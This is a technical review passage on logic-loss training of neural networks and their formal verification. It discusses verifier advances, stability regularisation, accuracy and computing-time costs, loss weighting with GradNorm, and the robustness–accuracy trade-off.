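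A count alone wouldn't separate the effects of stability and margins, because QLL could improve both. Researchers could also change the property to require that the true class lead each rival by at least t instead of zero. Raising t makes the proof harder without changing the weights, the box or the initial number of unstable units.

A follow-up test could raise t on the QLL networks until Marabou refutes about a third of the images, as it does for DL2 at t = 0. If the undecided share then also rises to about 37%, margins explain the original difference. If it stays much lower, the QLL networks are easier to verify for some other reason, and the counts would show whether stability is a likely reason.

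### What better verifiers could recover

A better verifier could prove a property for more images without any change in training, but only for images where the property holds. For the clothing and footwear property, 61.8% of images withstood the common attack on the DL2 networks. Even a perfect verifier could therefore raise DL2's proved share only from 31.0% to about 62%, below the 97.4% already proved for QLL at p = 1.

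The largest recent gain comes from *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025). Its verifier first runs α,β-CROWN briefly, then works through the undecided cases layer by layer. To bound each unit, it treats a few important ReLUs exactly and replaces the others with looser linear constraints, so it runs many small searches instead of one huge one.

The test networks had not been trained to be easy to verify. One is an MNIST network with just 500 ReLUs, and an attack on it at radius 0.026 failed for 90 of 100 images.

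| Verifier | Time limit (s) | Mean time (s) | Proved (%) | Undecided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | 10,000 | 6,200 | 28 | 62 |
| α,β-CROWN | 10 | 6.9 | 33 | 57 |
| α,β-CROWN | 2,000 | 1,026 | 40 | 50 |
| Liao and colleagues | – | 46 | 77 | 13 |

Giving α,β-CROWN 200 times longer settled only seven more images, while changing the method settled another 37 in far less time. If the logic-loss networks behave similarly, raising Marabou's 30-second limit would settle few additional cases, and a different verifier might settle many more. The networks differ in design and radius, so the gain could differ in size.

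How a network is trained can matter more than its size for how easily it can be verified. Liao and colleagues tested a network with 107,496 ReLUs that had been trained to be easy to verify, and α,β-CROWN reached a verdict on every image, taking two seconds per image on average. However, the network classified only 29% of images correctly.

Other recent work keeps the usual search but tries to avoid unnecessary cases. In the earlier example with four units, suppose the verifier is checking the case where the third unit is active, so x₁ ≥ 3x₂. At radius 0.1, the fourth unit's input, 2x₁ − 4x₂, is at least 2x₂, which is positive. The fourth unit must therefore be active too, so only three of the four cases are possible. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) presents a verifier that looks for units that become stable in this way during the search. Unlike stability training,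 it doesn't change the network, though that advantage matters less to a developer who plans to retrain anyway.

A verifier can also store the impossible combination and reuse it in later proofs. The third unit cannot be active while the fourth is inactive at radius 0.1, so that combination is also impossible in every smaller box inside that one. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) added this kind of reuse to Marabou in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*. They searched for the largest radius at which each of 1,000 MNIST images is robust, which requires many proofs on the same network. With reuse, Marabou completed the search for 185 images instead of 160, and the average time fell from 316 to 234 seconds. Reuse also made verification 1.92 times faster on average for a spacecraft docking problem, where they split the input region into smaller pieces.

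This memory could help a study that verifies each image at two radii, as Flinkow and colleagues did, if the study starts with the larger radius. It can't help with the first proof for an image, and retraining makes it useless because a combination that was impossible with the old weights may be possible with the new ones.

Which unit the verifier splits also matters. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) starts from the input at which the verifier's lower bound is furthest from proving the property, then splits the unit whose linear approximation contributes most to the error there. This isn't always the unit with the widest range. For example, a unit with inputs from −2 to 18 can have an error of 1 at that point, while one with inputs from −4 to 4 has an error of 2.

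On one CIFAR-10 network, the proposed splitting rule cut the average number of branches from 1,699 to 8, compared with a standard rule. On another, it raised the average from 33,533 to 52,884. The share of time-outs changed by at most one percentage point on each of the four networks tested. Better splitting rules can therefore save time on cases a verifier would solve anyway, but these results don't suggest that such rules would turn many undecided cases into proofs.

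### Adding a stability term to a logic loss

A developer could train for the property and for easy verification at once:

$$L\;=\;L_{\text{pred}}(x_0)\;+\;\lambda\,L_{\text{logic}}(x^*)\;-\;\mu\sum_j\tanh(1+l_j\,u_j)$$

Here x* is again the worst input that PGD finds, the sum covers all hidden units, and μ weights the stability loss. The last term depends only on the network and the box, so it would work with any logic.

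The closest evidence comes from Xiao and colleagues and from Liu and colleagues, who added their losses to adversarial training. For classification robustness, that is nearly the same as adding them to QLL at p = 1. In 2026, Flinkow and colleagues used weight decay for every network, including the baseline. Weight decay makes weights smaller but, unlike L1 regularisation, rarely makes them zero. L1 regularisation would be a sensible first addition, given how much it helped Xiao and colleagues.

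The benefit of making networks easier to verify would depend on how many true cases remain unproved. On clothing and footwear, QLL at p = 1 leaves so few images undecided that there is little to gain. On MNIST classification robustness, easier verification could raise the share of cases proved for QLL by up to about 22 percentage points.

Training for stability restricts a network more when the property is global, like those of ACAS Xu. A global property covers a single large box of inputs, and a unit that is stable throughout the box is linear there. If every unit were stable, the whole network would be linear over the box, which may be too simple for the task. Splitting the box before training, as ART does, would loosen this restriction, because each unit would need to be stable only within each piece.

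## What the training costs in accuracy and computing time

Training with a logic loss usually lowers accuracy, by anything from an amount too small to measure to more than ten percentage points. Each cell in the table shows accuracy in percent, with the share of cases that satisfy the property in brackets. All the figures come from papers by Flinkow and colleagues, and the first column gives each paper's year. Ranges cover several fuzzy logics or several values of QLL's constant p.

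| Property, data and training radius | Measured by | Baseline | DL2 | Fuzzy logics | QLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, MNIST, 0.4 (2024) | proof at 0.2 | 96.5 (0.6) | 93.1 (76.8) | 94.9 (73.6) | – |
| Threshold, MNIST, 0.4 (2024) | proof at 0.4 | 96.5 (0.0) | 93.1 (14.6) | 94.9 (5.4) | – |
| Standard robustness, MNIST, 0.4 (2024) | attack | 99.2 (0.0) | 93.0 (80.8) | 91.0 (93.5) | – |
| Standard robustness, MNIST, 0.3 (2025) | attack | 99.3 (0.5) | 97.0 (92.4) | 86.3 (92.2) | – |
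| Standard robustness, Fashion-MNIST, 0.2 (2024) | attack | 89.8 (0.0) | 79.2 (58.1) | 75.2 (86.9) | – |
| Traffic-sign groups, 16/255 (2024) | attack | 98.7 (63.6) | 98.3 (88.6) | 98.1 to 98.3 (92.8 to 94.2) | – |
| Threshold, MNIST, 0.1 (2026) | proof | 97.6 (2.0) | 97.6 (24.2) | – | 97.5 (93.4) |
| Classification robustness, MNIST, 0.2 (2026) | proof | 97.6 (0.0) | 97.1 (10.4) | 97.5 to 97.6 (0.0) | 96.1 (46.0) |
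| Clothing and footwear, 0.1 (2026) | proof | 87.4 (19.0) | 86.9 (31.0) | – | 84.4 to 85.3 (87.2 to 97.4) |
| Not both, dice, 4/255 (2026) | proof | 83.8 (12.4) | 83.7 (13.5) | 82.9 to 83.8 (11.8 to 12.9) | 82.9 to 84.4 (69.7 to 82.9) |

The attack figures probably overstate satisfaction, for the reasons given earlier, so the gains in those rows are less certain than the losses.

On MNIST, a small drop in accuracy can mean a large rise in errors. QLL's drop from 97.6% to 96.1% means 39 misclassified digits per thousand instead of 24. In the 2024 test of standard robustness, the fuzzy logic raised the number from 8 to 90. On the dice, no drop is visible, but accuracy varied so much between runs that a three-point loss could have gone unnoticed.

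A network can also lose accuracy without gaining any proofs. When Flinkow and colleagues trained with STL for classification robustness on Fashion-MNIST in 2026, accuracy fell from 87.4% to 84.6%, and Marabou did not prove the property for any image at the training radius. Vacuous satisfaction caused the largest drops in accuracy, to below 20% on CIFAR-10. The drone controller's prediction error rose roughly two- to sixfold.

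### Why the price varies

The effect on accuracy depends partly on how consistent the property is with the labels. The traffic-sign property requires the total probability of each group of signs to be at most 2% or at least 98%. A network that gives the correct sign a probability of at least 98% satisfies this, because every other group has at most 2%. The same outputs therefore lower both the logic loss and the prediction loss, and accuracy barely changed.

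Standard robustness doesn't depend on the label, so only the prediction loss trains the network to separate the classes. This property had some of the largest drops in accuracy in the table.

A larger radius makes the conflict worse. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, a radius of 0.4 lets an attack turn black into 0.4 and white into 0.6, which leaves a fifth of the original contrast. A radius of 0.3 leaves two fifths. DL2 lowered accuracy by 6.2 points at a radius of 0.4, but by only 2.3 points in a similar test that Flinkow and colleagues ran at 0.3 in 2025. The radius can't be the only cause, because the drop in accuracy with the fuzzy logic grew from 8.2 points at 0.4 to 13.0 points at 0.3. The 2025 test also halved the permitted change in output, from 0.1 to 0.05.

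A small network also has fewer units with which to fit both the labels and the property. Using a network small enough to verify lowers accuracy even without a logic loss. On MNIST, the 2024 baseline for the verification experiment reached 96.5%, while the baseline for standard robustness reached 99.2%. If network size explains most of that 2.7-point difference, it reduced accuracy more than adding the fuzzy loss did (1.6 points) and nearly as much as adding DL2 did (3.4 points).

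### Setting the weight λ

The weight on the logic loss gives the developer the most direct control over the price. In 2024 and 2025, Flinkow and colleagues set it with GradNorm, a method that Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, designed for networks that learn several tasks at once. GradNorm adjusts the weights during training to minimise

$$\sum_i \left|\,G_i-\bar G\,r_i^{\,\alpha}\right|$$

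where Gᵢ is the length of the gradient of weighted loss i, and Ḡ is the average of these lengths. To get rᵢ, the program divides each loss by its starting value, then divides the result by the average over all losses. A high rᵢ marks a loss that is falling slowly.

Suppose the prediction gradient has length 3 and the logic gradient has length 1, so the average is 2. The prediction loss has fallen to 20% of its starting value and the logic loss to 60%, which gives r values of 0.5 and 1.5. With α = 1, the target lengths are 1 and 3, so GradNorm lowers the weight on the prediction loss and raises the weight on the logic loss. With α = 0, both targets are 2, regardless of how far each loss has fallen.

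GradNorm requires an extra backward pass for each loss, though *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020) notes that measuring the gradients on only some of the weights saves time. Chen and colleagues found that GradNorm matched or beat an exhaustive grid search. However, it aims for equal progress on the losses, and a developer who needs proofs may accept a larger drop in accuracy than that balance produces. GradNorm also works poorly with signed losses such as QLL's, because it divides each loss by its starting value, which makes little sense when a loss can be zero or negative.

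The 2026 experiments used a simpler rule, gradient-norm matching:

$$\lambda \;=\; 0.5\,\frac{\lVert\nabla_\theta L_{\text{pred}}\rVert}{\lVert\nabla_\theta L_{\text{logic}}\rVert}$$

This rule, which keeps the logic gradient half as long as the prediction gradient, favors accuracy when the two conflict. If the prediction gradient has length 1 and θ now stands for the angle between the gradients, a small step of plain gradient descent lowers the prediction loss at a rate proportional to 1 + 0.5 cos θ, which is never below 0.5. The same step lowers the logic loss at a rate proportional to 0.5 + cos θ, which is negative when θ exceeds 120 degrees. Beyond that angle, the step improves the predictions but makes the property worse. This holds only approximately for these networks because their optimiser, AdamW, rescales each step, but it may still help explain why accuracy fell so little in most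 of the 2026 experiments.

### One setting gives a point, not a curve

Each value of λ gives one combination of accuracy and satisfaction, so varying λ traces a curve. A fair comparison of two logics compares their curves, but all three papers report one weighting rule with one setting per experiment, so each logic has only one point on its curve.

A single point is enough to compare two logics when their accuracies are about equal. On the MNIST threshold property in 2026, the accuracies of DL2 and QLL were within 0.1 points of each other, while QLL's proof rate was 69 points higher. A single point is also enough when one logic is better on both measures. In the 2025 test of standard robustness, DL2 and the fuzzy logic withstood the attack about equally often, but DL2 was almost 11 points more accurate.

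Most other comparisons are unclear. In the 2024 verification experiment, DL2 had more proofs and lower accuracy than the fuzzy logic at both radii in the table. Both networks could lie on the same trade-off curve between proofs and accuracy, with more weight on DL2's loss. On clothing and footwear, QLL at p = 1 had a proof rate 66 points higher than DL2's and accuracy 2.5 points lower. It seems unlikely that a heavier weight on DL2 would close that gap with the same drop in accuracy, but nobody has published that test.

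Combining the measures into one score still leaves the ranking of the logics dependent on which score is used. On the class-similarity property for CIFAR-10, the 2024 paper's score, which multiplies accuracy by attack-based satisfaction, puts Gödel's logic ahead of Goguen's, 0.51 to 0.42. The 2025 paper's score, which also multiplies by satisfaction on random inputs, would put Goguen's ahead, 0.41 to 0.33.

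A better experiment would train each logic with several fixed multiples of the 2026 weight, such as 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. Researchers could then compare the proved shares at equal accuracy, or report which logics are better on both measures.

### Whether robustness and accuracy must conflict

Flinkow and colleagues link the loss of accuracy to an argument by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018). *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* constructs a classification problem where robustness and accuracy unavoidably conflict. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time. It also has many weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution whose mean is slightly above zero when the label is +1 and slightly below zero when it is −1. Averaging enough weak features predicts the label more than 99% of the time. But an attack that subtracts twice the mean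 from every weak feature reverses the sign of their means, so the average then usually predicts the wrong label.

If a classifier is 99% accurate and the strong feature is misleading for 5% of inputs, the classifier can get at most a fifth of those inputs wrong. It must follow the weak features over the strong one for at least 80% of them. The attack can make the other 95% of inputs look exactly like misleading inputs from the opposite class, and the classifier will then get at least 80% of them wrong. Its accuracy under attack is at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without this attack. More data wouldn't help, because the conflict between accuracy and robustness is inherent in the problem.

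Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reply in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real image classes don't overlap like this. They found that the closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by 0.212 in at least one pixel value, about seven times the usual attack radius of 0.031. If classes are at least twice the attack radius apart, assigning each image to the nearest class is both accurate and robust, because an attacked image stays within that radius of its own class and at least that far from every other. They blame the conflict between accuracy and robustness on training methods that generalise poorly or let the output change too quickly, and found that dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrowed the gap.

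The closest MNIST training digits from different classes are 0.737 apart, so boxes of radius 0.4 around them overlap. But such pairs must be rare, because every test digit is at least 0.812 from all training digits of other classes. Overlap therefore probably explains little of the six to eight points lost on standard robustness.

Training may fail to find an accurate and robust classifier even when one exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) gives an example in which one input value reveals the label but is easily altered. A robust classifier must use the remaining values, which also determine the label, but through an arbitrary rule. Learning to read the single value is easy, but learning this rule would require examples of a large share of all possible combinations of values, and the number of combinations doubles with each added value.

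Adversarial training still usually makes image classifiers less accurate. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The average loss of accuracy ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 points across four benchmarks, and only two classifiers beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. About half the comparisons used a similar design rather than the same one, but exact matches gave a similar range, from 4.0 to 14.0 points. Individual gaps are rough because the accuracies of the ordinary networks came from published results with different training methods.

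These results don't show that the loss of accuracy is inevitable. The mean accuracy of the robust CIFAR-10 classifiers rose from 87.0% for 2019 publications to 91.4% for 2024 ones, which is consistent with better methods reducing the loss. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) lists several such methods, including using extra unlabelled data, but still calls the trade-off hard to handle.

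Robust training can even improve accuracy when there is little data, as Tsipras and colleagues found on small samples of MNIST. The same effect might have helped offset any accuracy loss on the small set of dice photographs.

It is unclear how much, if any, of the lost accuracy and added computing time in training with logic losses comes from the logic. QLL's 1.5-point drop on MNIST classification robustness may be due entirely to adversarial training.

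### Computing time

Training is slow mainly because of the search for violations. In the 2026 experiments, each search on MNIST took 20 steps from each of two starting points, or 40 forward and backward passes per batch of images, compared with one in ordinary training. The ranges of settings in the 2024 paper imply between 60 and 2,800 extra passes, though a graphics processor can run the search from several starting points in parallel.

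The 2026 experiments took about 3 days and 17 hours for training and 8 days and 19 hours for verification on one desktop computer with a high-end graphics card. They covered roughly 250 networks, so each took about 20 minutes to train and 50 minutes to verify. The verification time covers two radii but only about 100 images per network on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Verifying all 10,000 test images would take more than three days per network. Tracing curves with five weights per logic would take about 19 days of training and 44 days of verification on the same machine.

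Much of the verification time goes to cases that end without an answer. Verifying 7,500 cases in the 2024 experiment took 18 hours and 53 minutes, and 1,425 of them reached the 30-second limit. If Marabou ran the cases one at a time, those 1,425 cases took almost 12 hours, or 63% of the total.

These totals are therefore a poor guide to larger networks. Training time grows roughly in proportion to the computation in each pass. Verification time can grow exponentially with the number of unstable ReLUs, but a time limit caps the measured total. With a limit of 30 seconds per image, verifying 500 images at one radius takes at most about four hours for a network of any size, but the share of images left undecided may approach 100%.

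A larger network could reduce the loss of accuracy but would be harder to verify. Certified training makes some larger networks verifiable, though on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 most of those networks were 23 to 30 percentage points less accurate than an adversarially trained one. For a developer using only a logic loss, verification time is likely to limit network size long before training time does.
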